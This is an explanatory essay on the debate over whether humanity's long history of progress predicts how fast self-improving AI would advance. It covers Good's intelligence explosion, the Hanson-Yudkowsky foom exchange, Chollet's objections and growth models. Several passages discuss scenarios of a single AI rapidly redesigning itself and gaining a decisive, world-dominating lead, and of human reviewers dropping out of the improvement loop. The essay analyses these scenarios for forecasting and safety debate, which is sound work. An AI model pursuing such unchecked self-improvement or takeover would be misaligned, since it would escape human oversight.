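# Human progress as a precedent for self-improving AI: the dispute over the analogy

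## What is being compared, and why it matters

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers use the term mainly for machines that help design their own successors. Humans have been doing something that looks similar for about ten thousand years. Farming fed larger populations, which contained more inventors. Writing let each generation start from what the last one knew, and science and professional engineering turned invention into a profession whose methods people could study and improve.

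Some writers conclude that humanity is already a self-improving system, and that the runaway self-improvement others predict for AI would continue the same process in machines. Others, above all the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, answer that farming and science did not change the human brain, whereas an AI could rewrite the algorithms it thinks with. Some people who worry about AI imagine a single machine improving itself for a week and then taking over the world. Human history can help us judge how likely that is only if the two processes are alike.

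### Good's argument

The idea that a machine could improve itself far beyond human intelligence is usually traced to I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

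In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out the step that makes the process repeat. A machine more intelligent than people is better than people at designing machines, so it can design something more intelligent than the best machine people could design. Since people designed it, it can design something more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to its successor.

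This reasoning doesn't specify how large each step is or how long it takes. If each new machine gains half as much as the one before, the sequence never ends, but the total gain never exceeds twice the first step. Chalmers later named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which says that a given increase in a system's intelligence leads to an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) calls this issue "returns on cognitive reinvestment" and treats it as the central open question of the subject.

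Good measured the "explosion" against human progress. Three years before his famous paper, Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, working up from there to a baby and then a "baby Newton", and finally teaching the machine its own construction and asking it to design a larger and cheaper one. He expected an "explosive" development in science to follow, which he defined in an endnote as one far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

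### The vocabulary

Writers differ over how broadly to define "recursive self-improvement". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the term for everything from people doing almost all the work of improving AI to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a reference page on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate has taken place, is stricter. It counts human progress as self-improvement but not as recursive, because people still think with the brains that *Homo sapiens* had fifty thousand years ago. Whether human progress is recursive depends largely on what counts as "the system". No single brain has redesigned itself, but a society has rebuilt a good deal of what it uses to invent, if its libraries, schools and laboratories count as parts of it.

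"Foom" is an informal name for an AI's very fast, local rise from modest to overwhelming ability through recursive self-improvement. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) blog, Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size. An intelligence explosion need not be a foom, since it could involve many companies at once or happen more slowly. Chalmers allows decades for AI to go from slightly above human level to far above it.

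"Singularity" causes the most trouble. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings, and three of them matter here:

- Infinite growth in finite time, which is close to the mathematician's sense. Sandberg remarks that few people, if any, think it plausible.
- A sharp rise in the growth rate. The economist Robin Hanson uses the word this way in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), and counts the Industrial Revolution and the start of farming as earlier singularities.
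- A change too large to see past. For the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), it is "a point where our models must be discarded".

The claim that the singularity has already happened is therefore true almost by definition in Hanson's sense and false in the mathematical sense. In the remaining sense, its truth depends on the observer, since a forager could hardly have foreseen a city. Vinge would still have rejected the claim, because he considered the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity, and ordinary technical progress would not qualify however fast it was.

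### Three shapes of growth

Arguments about speed usually come down to doubling times. Let A be whatever is growing: the size of an economy, say, or the ability of an AI. A common model makes the rate of growth depend on the size already reached:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here k is a constant and the exponent r sets how strongly A's size feeds back into its growth. With r = 0 there is no feedback, and A grows linearly, by the same amount each year. With r = 1 it grows exponentially, by the same percentage each year. With any r above 1 it grows hyperbolically, by a percentage that rises as A gets bigger. The table shows how many years each successive doubling takes if the first takes two years in every case.

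| Doubling | Linear (r = 0) | Exponential (r = 1) | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3rd | 8 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 4th | 16 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 5th | 32 | 2 | 0.125 |
| All five | 62 | 10 | 3.875 |

The hyperbolic column never adds up to more than four years, however many rows it has, and the formula reaches infinity at four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a case of this kind in 1985. In his example, computing speed doubles with every two years of research, and the researchers are programs running on the computers they improve, so each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next. Real processes run into limits that the formula leaves out, so people who use such models expect them to fail before the infinite point. The models can still fit well for a while, and cover an enormous range of growth in that time.

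The three curves are also hard to tell apart early on. After two years, each process has doubled in size. After three, the linear one is 2.5 times its starting size, the exponential about 2.8 times and the hyperbolic 4 times.

### The exchange of 2008

The best-known argument over the human precedent took place in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, between Hanson, who teaches economics at George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, a research fellow at MIRI. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to improve them repeatedly in secret until it can undercut most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance, and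 then why anyone who doubted UberTool should believe the same story about a small team's AI. Yudkowsky replied that the company would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains or human brains, and that farming "sets too low a standard".

Hanson and Yudkowsky were trying to predict different things. Hanson was asking how fast the world economy would grow once machines could do most human mental work, and how widely the gains would spread. He had suggested, based on the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry, that an economy then doubling about every fifteen years might come to double in between a week and a month. Yudkowsky was asking what would happen inside one AI that had begun to work on its own design, and whether it could become overwhelmingly capable before anyone else caught up. Neither expected slow change, but they disagreed about whether past transitions were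 a sound basis for the forecast and whether the gains would stay in one place.

### Classification, speed and locality

Three claims in this dispute answer separate questions: that humanity improves itself too, that AI will improve at a familiar pace, and that no one will gain a decisive lead. Readers can easily take the first as support for the second, and the second as support for the third.

If human progress fits the definition of recursive self-improvement, we can still infer very little about pace, because processes of very different speeds fit the same definition. Yudkowsky sorts the possibilities by the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible. If that number is below one, progress eventually stops. If it is slightly above one, progress compounds steadily, much as the world economy has done for decades. If it is well above one, progress explodes.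 In all three cases, improvements lead to further improvements.

Someone could agree with LessWrong that human progress is not recursive and still expect AI to bring explosive growth by another route. Hanson's forecast of monthly doublings requires only machines that do most mental work about as well as people do, and that factories can produce far faster than parents and schools can raise new workers. No machine has to become smarter than a person or redesign itself.

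The question of speed is whether the pace of human progress predicts the pace of AI improvement. This depends on how long each round of the loop takes as well as how much improvement it brings. Training a human researcher takes decades. For AI, Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes a software loop, where the main delay is training a new model, from slower loops that also involve designing chips and building chip factories. A precedent that is a good guide to one of these loops could be a poor guide to another.

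Locality concerns whether gains stay inside one group or system or spread to everyone. Hanson's scenario is very fast but not at all local, since the whole economy speeds up together. Gains can also be local but slow. Natural selection is slow, yet Hanson observed in his exchange with Yudkowsky that our form of life seems to have eliminated every trace of any rival form on Earth.

Faster growth can make progress more local by widening the gap between a leader and its rivals. If two rivals' abilities grow exponentially and one is six months behind, the size of the lead depends on the growth rate. The leader is ahead by a factor of about 1.2 if ability doubles every two years, and by a factor of 64 if it doubles every month. The larger gap lasts only if the follower cannot copy, buy or steal what the leader has, and people who agree about growth rates can disagree about whether the follower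 can do so.

### What depends on the answer

Chalmers writes that an intelligence explosion could bring cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty, or else an arms race between warring machines and the end of the human race. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives several reasons why speed affects which of these outcomes people could steer towards. Faster progress in AI leaves less time for safety research, for deliberation inside the companies and for the rest of society to respond. Larger jumps between one model and the next remove the chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful systems. A wider gap between the leader and the runner-up makes it more likely that the winner takes everything. None of this requires hyperbolic growth, since a steady tenfold speed-up would already pack a decade of progress into each year.

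If human progress is a good precedent, people can use history to put rough bounds on how quickly self-improving AI might change the world. They can ask how abruptly growth has ever accelerated and how long the change took to show in everyday life, and they can expect some warning. Those bounds may still allow very fast growth, since Hanson took the precedent seriously and arrived at an economy that doubles within a month. If the precedent is bad, history doesn't provide even these bounds, and a long record of gradual change is no reason to expect more of it. That doesn't mean an explosion is coming, because AI might just as well improve more slowly than history suggests.

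Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with the first human-made nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago on 2 December 1942. As the team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in short steps, the neutron level rose after each step and then settled. Fermi, who had worked out the physics beforehand, announced that after the next pull the level would keep climbing, although the trend suggested it would settle again. It did keep climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later. The growth was this slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerge after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had sustained the same multiplication by themselves, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the same growth would have taken under two seconds. Yudkowsky uses the example to show how a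 trend can hold at every step until the mechanism behind it changes, not as evidence that minds behave like uranium. He worries that nobody understands the mechanisms of thought as well as Fermi understood neutrons.

### What the evidence can settle

Conceptual argument can largely answer the question of classification, which depends on what counts as the system and what counts as changing it, but it yields no growth rates. Mathematical models show what growth follows from a given assumption about returns to research, but not which assumption is true. Returns to research here means how much further improvement a given amount of effort yields as people use up the easier ideas. Long-run estimates of population and output are evidence about speed, but only for humanity as a whole, and they become guesswork for the distant past. Assessing locality requires looking at which groups displaced which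 others, partly through archaeology.

Comparisons with apes and experiments on how people learn from one another help separate the contribution of human brains from that of accumulated knowledge. The distinction matters because an AI might be able to change both. Case histories of groups that built tools for their own use come closest to UberTool, but there are few of them, and every cycle of improvement depended on people working at human speed. The only direct observations of the disputed process come from AI systems that already help build other AI systems, though people still do part of the work.

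## The argument that humanity already improves itself

In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky complained that he kept meeting people who said humanity was already improving itself, going through a foom or in a singularity. The first commenter on Overcoming Bias began with "People like me" and pointed out that computers help design the next generation of computers, doing more of the work each time. Another comment added that people don't think with bare brains but "soak them in culture and then augment them with machinery".

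Several writers have made this case at greater length. They agree that something larger than a brain is improving itself, but disagree about what it is. Their candidates include people together with their computers, a single company, civilization as a whole, and the markets and bureaucracies of the nineteenth century. The writers also draw very different conclusions about AI.

### People and their machines

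In *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now*, Tim Tyler objects to Good's definition because he thinks the logic of an intelligence explosion doesn't require Good's ultraintelligent machine. In his view, it requires only an intelligent system that can modify its own algorithm, and he believes we already have one in "the man-machine symbiosis", meaning people working with their machines.

Most of Tyler's examples come from computing. Nobody could design a modern processor without computers, or build one without elaborate machinery. Software also does much of what programmers once did by hand. He started out writing machine code on a computer with 32 kilobytes of memory, most of it reserved for the screen, and spent a lot of his time making programs fit. Software now translates high-level languages into machine code, manages memory, reorganizes code without changing what it does, finds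 errors and runs tests.

One objection is that the people who design computers are no more intelligent than their grandparents, so humanity has not improved the intelligence that does the designing. Tyler answers that networks of people design today's machines with the help of other machines, and that both the networks and the machines keep getting better. Yudkowsky himself had accepted that people with brain-computer interfaces could start an intelligence explosion by designing better interfaces. Tyler says that keyboards, mice, eyes and arms have served as such interfaces for decades.

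If Tyler is right about the system, machines will gradually take over from humans, one kind of task after another, and progress will already be fast by the time machines write most of the code. People will still review the machines' work, but less often as they gain confidence in it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes roughly this kind of handover inside one AI company. Until 2023 its staff wrote the code themselves. For the next two years or so they copied snippets from chatbots, and after that coding agents began to write and edit whole files.

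Even if people leave the loop gradually, progress can speed up greatly. Suppose machines take one day for each round of improvement and people take thirty days to review it. If people review every round, a round takes 31 days. If they review every tenth round, the average falls to 4 days, and if they review every hundredth, it falls to 1.3. Progress is then about 24 times as fast as at the start, even though people are still reviewing. Whether this change takes decades or a few months depends on how quickly the reviewers come to trust the results. The first commenter on Overcoming Bias, who otherwise makes Tyler's case, expected humans leaving the loop to be one of the few dramatic developments left, because the loop could then run "at more like full speed".

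Tyler's own history of the process also gives little reason to expect a steady pace. He traces the process back to the first animal brains and quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that the largest nervous systems have doubled in size about every fifteen million years since the Cambrian explosion, some 550 million years ago. Moravec adds that the processing power of robot controllers doubles every year or two. If brains and robot controllers belong to one continuous process, that process has already become about ten million times faster.

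### Intel and the economy around it

The software engineer Ramez Naam made the argument in a 2010 piece, which Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam says that greater-than-human intelligences are all around us, in the form of groups of people who work together electronically and draw on software and vast online stores of knowledge. His main example is Intel, whose engineers use computers to design faster chips, which then go into the computers they use for the next design. Those computers run more sophisticated simulations and take over more of the work from the many hundreds of people on each project.

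Intel therefore has a direct feedback loop between what it makes and what it can do, yet it never pulled far ahead of the rest of the world. Naam notes that its percentage growth slowed as it got larger. Google's percentage growth in revenue, staff and servers also slowed over time. He concludes only that neither superintelligence nor the ability to improve oneself *always* leads to runaway growth, because other forces tend to slow it.

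The example is weaker than it looks because Naam describes a loop in chip design but measures the growth of companies. Intel's revenue depends on demand for chips, so it can level off once the company has filled its market, even if its chips keep improving just as fast. A better test would be how fast chips improve for a given amount of research. That test would give Naam some support, since sustaining progress has taken ever more investment. Intel also sells its chips, so rival designers get faster computers too. And in Naam's account, machines reduce the designers' work but do not replace them.

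In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky asked what, other than diminishing returns, could plausibly hold back an AI. He thought that governments and bureaucracies slow human economic growth, and that an AI would not face such obstacles because they come from people "being stupid and having conflicting incentives". This is a reasonable answer for bureaucratic obstacles but a poor one for a shortage of chips or electricity.

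Vinding's argument relies on those shortages. Intel is a tiny part of the world economy and depends on the rest of it. Even if a million times as many agents suddenly went to work on software, he argues, hardware production and energy would soon hold them back, and further progress would require advancing the whole economy. He therefore thinks an intelligence explosion is possible only if the economy can explode too. He accepts that economic growth has accelerated sharply before, but recent trends in the economy and in hardware make him sceptical that it will happen again.

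Much depends on how soon a shortage of hardware would stop AI systems from improving software. If they could first make software a hundred times more efficient on existing chips, Vinding would be right about the bottleneck, but there would still have been an explosion of sorts. We can't learn from economic statistics how much room for improvement there is in software.

### Civilization as the thinking system

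The best-known version of the argument is *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, a 2017 essay by François Chollet, who created the popular neural-network library Keras. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

Chollet holds that human intelligence lies mostly outside the brain. A gifted person born ten thousand years ago would have grown up with a single language of fewer than 5,000 words and would never have learned to read. A modern scientist relies on computers, colleagues, notes and mathematical notation. Billions of people have lived, and none has designed an intelligence greater than their own. Civilization may eventually do so, because it has accumulated knowledge and tools over thousands of years. An AI, like a person, would then be one contributor to the civilization that builds its successors.

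Chollet also claims that civilization's self-improvement has produced only linear progress. He says physicists achieved about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He developed the point in a 2019 interview, AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*. There he argues that science uses exponentially growing resources but advances at a steady rate, and that people who think otherwise are counting papers and patents, which mainly reflect the number of scientists. As evidence, he cites the physicist Michael Nielsen, who asked experts to rate the significance of past discoveries and found no upward trend in physics, biology or medicine. Chollet argues that as a field matures, the easy discoveries run out, newcomers have more to learn, researchers spend more time coordinating, and experiments cost more. He compares science to a device that accelerates in proportion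 to its own acceleration but never reaches infinite speed because of air friction.

Yudkowsky mainly objects that the category is too broad. If "self-improving" covers every process with a positive feedback loop, it includes a fission bomb as well as Chollet's examples: robots that make better robots, empires that use conquered resources for further conquest, and money that earns interest. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of taking comfort from so broad a category "precedented, therefore harmless". The same reasoning would imply that society will cope with a supernova because it has coped with hydrogen bombs, which release heat by fusing light elements.

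Yudkowsky uses the board game Go to argue against the claim that an intelligence can't get far beyond the civilization around it. Human skill at Go comes from centuries of recorded games and from teachers, and no isolated person could reinvent it. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero had neither, yet after three days of playing against itself it was far better than any human. Yudkowsky sees no sharp line between learning Go this way and learning to reason or do science. But there is at least one relevant difference. A Go program has the rules built in and can compute at once who won, whereas a scientist may have to wait months for an experiment to show whether an idea was any good.

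Yudkowsky's second example is a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's best player, beat a team of thousands who discussed their moves in an online forum with guidance from four chess masters. He infers that human brains work together inefficiently because speech carries so little information between them. The speed at which human civilization improves may therefore be a poor guide to how fast a system whose parts communicate better would improve.

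Chollet wrote that brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky disagrees, and imagines AI researchers running a thousand times faster inside a computer, able to program but not to carry out new physics or biology experiments. He guesses that AI might then advance 50 times as fast, but that giving today's researchers computers a thousand times faster would speed up their work at most fivefold. He expects other bottlenecks to cancel out most of the researchers' extra speed, but thinks the remaining gain would still be enormous.

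The two men also read the historical record differently. Yudkowsky says a graph of world economic output refutes the claim that progress is linear. But output grows partly because population grows, and it can rise exponentially while important discoveries arrive at a steady rate. Yudkowsky himself broadly accepts that progress in physics, mathematics and medicine has not sped up recently, which he blames on bureaucracy.

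The computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed with parts of Chollet's essay, including the point that intelligence alone rarely explains a person's influence, but disagreed about the speed of scientific progress. He thinks science has been accelerating because scientists use its results to make more progress. For example, computer simulations help physicists, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He expects better tools to continue this acceleration, with no need to simulate geniuses.

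Crivello, in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, goes further and uses Chollet's premise to argue for an intelligence explosion. He likes the idea of civilization as an external brain, but thinks this brain has already "gone exponential". He argues that it lacks talented people, and cites the seven-figure salaries AI companies pay to get them. Once someone builds an AI better than such people, he argues, its owners can run a million copies. Crivello also doubts that people combine as well as computers do. He asks how 50,000 humans would have fared at Go against DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which used about as much power as their brains combined. The closest case he can think of is an online experiment in which 1.2 million players together took 394 hours to finish a Pokémon game that a child can finish in about 25.

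### Societies that think

In a version of the argument published in *Science*, society itself becomes more intelligent. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) argues that each earlier "intelligence explosion" created a new social unit that could think, rather than upgrading individual brains. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to reconstruct all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then allowed institutions to coordinate over longer periods than any of their members could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their role in the wider economy, and the system he worked in was "functionally more intelligent than he was".

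Evans and colleagues also use primate intelligence as an example, since it rose with the size of social groups. The example fits their thesis badly because individual brains changed too. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar, whose work they cite for it, found that primates in larger groups have a larger neocortex relative to the rest of the brain.

They see AI as the next step in the same sequence, because developers train language models on the accumulated record of human communication. They find social behaviour even inside single models. Their earlier research found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason in writing before they answer, produce something like a debate between different points of view. When the researchers strengthened this conversational style, accuracy on hard problems improved. Reinforcement learning made the behaviour more common even when it rewarded only correct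 answers.

Evans and colleagues therefore expect the next explosion to involve billions of people and even more AI agents, and to look more like the growth of a city than the rise of a single mind. They want more work on institutions for this mixed society, such as government AI systems that audit a company's hiring algorithm. In the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl similarly calls corporations, democracies and religions existing forms of superintelligence, and warns that digital systems become dangerous when engineers separate them from people.

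None of this implies slow growth. Evans and colleagues assume that intelligence will become radically more powerful, and they say that the explosion is "already here". The argument also does not imply that the gains will spread. Evans and colleagues describe agents that copy themselves, divide up a task and recombine the results, and one company could run a whole society of such agents in its own data centres. Yudkowsky made the related point in his reply to Chollet that if a hundred agents pursue a goal as coherently as one, their number makes little practical difference to everyone else.

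### A singularity in the past

The statistician Shalizi (2010), in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, places the singularity in the long nineteenth century and says it was over by the end of 1918. He calls this a "semi-crank pet notion", but he finds that the Industrial Revolution fits each of the usual descriptions of the singularity: technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, life changed in profoundly disorienting ways, old limits of space and time disappeared, and people embraced a fusion with machines.

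Shalizi sees markets and modern bureaucracies as a counterpart to the vast, inhuman intelligences of science fiction. They process information on a huge scale, tend to expand, and operate without regard for the people inside them. He says they are not intelligent in the way we experience intelligence, whereas Naam and Weyl call organizations superintelligent.

The political scientist Henry Farrell, in Programmable Mutter's *Vico's Singularity*, treats current arguments about AI as footnotes to the confusion that the Industrial Revolution produced. He says we do not fully understand markets, bureaucracies or democracies either, but we moderate them and set them against one another to make room for our lives. The economic historian DeLong takes up the claim with different dates in *As Cosma Shalizi Says, the Singularity*. He says the period from 1750 to 1870 opened up the possibilities and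 the period from 1870 to 2010 set the patterns for the future.

Shalizi uses "singularity" to mean a change too large for people beforehand to see past. His case is good in that sense, but it doesn't predict how AI will develop. One transformation that ended in 1918 doesn't rule out another, and people who lived through the first couldn't be sure how fast the next would be.

### From self-improvement to pace

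The argument that AI will improve at a familiar pace can be set out in six steps:

1. What people can achieve depends mostly on systems larger than one brain, made up of other people, records, tools and institutions.
2. People use these systems to improve the systems themselves.
3. Humanity is therefore already a self-improving system, and has been for a long time.
4. Its improvement has been gradual and has not run away.
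5. AI is a new part of this system and not a separate one.
6. AI will therefore improve at a pace similar to that of human progress so far.

Chollet accepts all six, and Vinding leans towards the conclusion. Tyler agrees that humanity is improving itself and that AI belongs to the same process. He takes this to mean that the explosion has begun, and he rules out only a sudden jump. Evans and colleagues predict that AI will be social but do not forecast its pace. Barak and Crivello accept that civilization improves itself but deny that it has done so at a steady, linear rate.

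Even if the first five statements are true, the sixth does not follow, because a new part can change the speed of a whole system. Suppose one station on an assembly line takes ten minutes per item and every other station takes one. A faster machine speeds up the line only if it is at the slow station. The argument therefore also needs the premise that whatever has limited the pace of human progress will limit AI about as tightly.

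Some of the limits Chollet describes are specific to humans. People take decades to learn what earlier generations knew, and they coordinate by talking. Yudkowsky points out that every newborn has to start from nothing, whereas software can be copied along with what it has learned. Other limits would apply to any researcher, human or machine. Easy discoveries run out, and a particle accelerator costs the same whoever designs the experiment.

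If scientific progress is steady while resources grow exponentially, as Chollet claims, then each doubling of resources brings about the same amount of progress. As a rough test, suppose resources double every twenty years. If AI allowed them to double every year, progress would still be linear, but twenty times as fast. Chollet's observation ties the pace of discovery to the growth of research resources but sets no limit on that growth. He suggested in the interview that society adjusts its spending to keep progress linear, because that is what researchers expect. If so, a company or government that wanted faster progress could spend more. Vinding's point about hardware and energy is a better defence of the extra premise, because copies of an AI need chips and electricity to run.

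Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving cars from 2017 to 2022, said in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that humanity has been in an intelligence explosion for decades. He said he had looked for the effect of computers and the iPhone in figures for economic output and could not find it, because each spread so slowly that its effect blended into the same exponential curve. He puts the use of AI by engineers at AI companies to build the next models, which is already happening, in the same category as their use of search engines and code editors. He expects economic growth to stay at around 2% a year.

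Patel replied that the pace of human progress has not been constant. Economic growth rose from about 0.2% a year before the Industrial Revolution to about 2% after it, without any single magical invention. A precedent based on only the last two centuries suggests growth of 2%, which doubles the economy about every 35 years, but one that includes the earlier jump allows for 20%, which doubles it in less than four. Patel also thinks that AI able to replace human workers would differ from earlier inventions, because it would add billions of workers to an economy that is short of them. Karpathy answered that computers have been replacing labour all along, and said he was suspicious of the records from before the Industrial Revolution.

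Patel and Karpathy were partly talking about different kinds of AI. Patel was asking about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Karpathy defines as a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. Yet Karpathy's forecast assumes that AI will do some things well, fail at others and spread gradually. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this partly denies the premise of the question. If people still have to do the tasks that AI fails at, they will limit how fast the economy grows, and 2% growth is a reasonable guess. An AI that could do those tasks too would remove that limit, but Karpathy's evidence comes from computers and phones, which did not remove it.

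## The argument that rewriting a mind's own code is different

Yudkowsky bases his case against the human precedent on the fact that farming, writing, computers and phones left the human brain much as it was. He made this case in two 2008 essays, "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion" and "Recursive Self-Improvement", both included in his collected debate with Hanson.

### The protected level

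Yudkowsky begins by defining an optimization process as anything that reliably finds good designs among a vastly larger number of useless ones. Randomly shuffling the parts of a car would almost never produce something that could carry passengers, so whatever keeps producing cars must be doing a great deal of searching. Natural selection and human thought are both optimization processes. In each case he separates the object level, what the process makes, from the meta level, the process itself.

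In biology, cats and butterflies are on the object level. The meta level is the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, which is far simpler than a cat. New adaptations make further adaptations possible, so life becomes more elaborate, but the cycle that produces them hardly ever changes. Yudkowsky compares this cycle to an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions in other programs. The interpreter stays the same however often people rewrite those programs. He describes such a part as protected because its own work does not change it.

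He argues that the brain is the protected level in human history. Each scientific discovery helps people make others, but today's scientists have the same prefrontal cortex and cerebellum as the first farmers. People have also invented better ways of thinking, but these affect the brain only superficially. The first person to work out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence, did not start to think in accordance with it. No training can turn a randomly chosen person into Einstein, even though Einstein's brain presumably differed from other people's only in minor genetic details.

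An AI able to redesign itself completely could revise everything that did its thinking. It would still depend on things that played no part in the thinking and that it could not change, such as the laws of physics and, at first, the machine code of its processor.

Yudkowsky concludes that people who extend graphs of economic growth into the future plot output against time when they should plot it against the power of whatever produces it. The choice hardly matters while the human brain stays constant. Once the producer begins to improve, output could follow a completely different path over time, even if its relation to the producer's power stayed the same.

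He allows for intermediate cases. If a series of new drugs each added five points to people's IQ, he could believe that the economy would come to double every seven years or so. But he finds it absurd to predict the same one-month doubling time whether the next big invention is a set of drugs or a superintelligence. Hanson replied that he had never claimed the two would have the same effect. His estimate was for whatever the next big innovation turned out to be, and he was uncertain which innovations would bring which growth rates.

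### Five levels

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky divides the work behind any achievement into five levels, though he calls the boundaries partly arbitrary. The table gives his account of each level in human history.

| Level | What it is | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive | The process that builds the brain, which for humans is natural selection | Stayed roughly constant in power |
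| Cognitive | The brain's own algorithms, such as those for seeing and remembering | Developed over a few hundred million years, then stayed roughly constant for the last ten thousand |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge about how to discover things, such as mathematics and scientific method | Advanced through major insights, some of which led to others |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories, such as how gravity works | Fed on itself and grew at a roughly exponential rate |
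| Object | Particular tasks, such as building a bridge | Output grew exponentially, at a rate that seems to have risen over the long run |

All five levels contribute to a bridge. Evolution produced brains, people with those brains developed science, scientists worked out how gravity behaves, and engineers used that knowledge to build the bridge. There is also some feedback in the other direction, since a richer society can support more scientists. Yudkowsky accepts that science and professional specialization changed the rate of human progress, but building a bridge has never changed how brains store memories.

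He soon added a postscript questioning one entry. He was not sure humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all its earlier history, though he was willing to believe it had produced more goods. His argument doesn't depend on this entry, because it requires only that the top two levels stayed the same while the others changed.

Yudkowsky illustrates what it would mean to join the bottom level to the top by imagining an AI with two programming jobs. The first is to write a program that plays chess. The AI uses what it knows to write the program but remains unchanged itself, as a human programmer would. The second is to find a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. Because the AI itself uses such an algorithm, it can install a better one if it finds it, which makes this object-level task part of the process that builds the mind. The AI will then have a better memory for every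 later job, including its next attempt to improve its memory.

Yudkowsky pictured a program that could read and edit its own instructions. Most of the ability of today's language models lies in billions of numbers set during training, which neither people nor the models can read the way they read code. A model can still contribute to self-improvement by finding a better way to train its successor, but each round then requires a training run, which takes much longer than editing a file.

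### Two claims about farming and source code

In response to people who say that humanity is already going through a foom, Yudkowsky argues that inventing agriculture and using the surplus to support professional inventors is different from "directly rewriting your own source code in RAM", the computer's working memory. He says people have to accept this distinction before they can argue about whether the two will behave alike. He also makes the stronger claim that they will behave very differently in practice.

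The modest claim is hard to reject. Even someone who believes that AI will improve at exactly the pace of human science can accept it, because the claim is only that giving both processes the same name does not settle the question.

Yudkowsky defends the strong claim partly by arguing that people underrate the brain's algorithms because they cannot observe them. People know what they see but not how the visual cortex produces it. When they explain an achievement, they therefore credit the knowledge and methods they are aware of. Besides comparing humans with chimpanzees, he cites early AI research, in which programmers entered large numbers of facts by hand and the systems still showed no real intelligence. He compares those facts to human words played back by a tape recorder. If algorithms matter that much, a process that improves them could achieve far more than one that only adds knowledge.

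The example shows that facts are of little use without good algorithms, but it doesn't show that better algorithms would keep producing large gains once a system had good ones.

His other reason is the feedback loop. History contains no case in which the final output fed directly back into the design of the mind that produced it, and he expects progress in such a loop either to die out quickly or to explode.

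A system can rewrite its own code without improving much. Yudkowsky's own example is an optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into machine instructions and makes the result run faster. Running such a compiler on its own code makes it perhaps 50% faster, but the improvement stops there because the compiler is no better at finding improvements than it was before. No farmer or scientist has ever rewritten a brain in this way, yet farming brought people much larger gains than rewriting brings the compiler.

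The strong claim therefore also requires that the AI can find changes that make it better at finding changes, and that enough such changes exist to keep the process going. Hanson similarly said that the ability to alter one's own meta level need not come with the wisdom to alter it usefully.

Readers of the essay raised practical doubts about whether an AI could find such changes. A professional programmer asked what "better" would mean for a memory algorithm, since a new version might store things well but retrieve them badly, or give better answers more slowly. He also expected that few standard algorithms could be improved much. Yudkowsky answered that a sophisticated AI would know what its memory was for and which other tasks relied on it, so it could judge the trade-offs. Another reader argued that a mind is too tangled for anyone to replace one part without breaking the rest, and predicted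 many dead AIs. Yudkowsky replied that people can upgrade parts of plenty of software separately. He also admitted that a badly written AI with no insight into its own workings would gain much less from self-improvement and would probably stay inert. The strong claim therefore applies only to AIs that understand themselves well.

### Is the brain really protected?

Other objections are to the modest claim, or at least to the sharp line that Yudkowsky draws around the brain.

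One reader pointed out that brains do change. Adults grow new cells in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and when people who were born blind learn braille, the brain areas devoted to their fingers expand. Yudkowsky answered that by "constant brains" he meant brains with constant rules for learning, not constant connections. Similarly, the numbers in a spreadsheet can change while its formulas stay the same.

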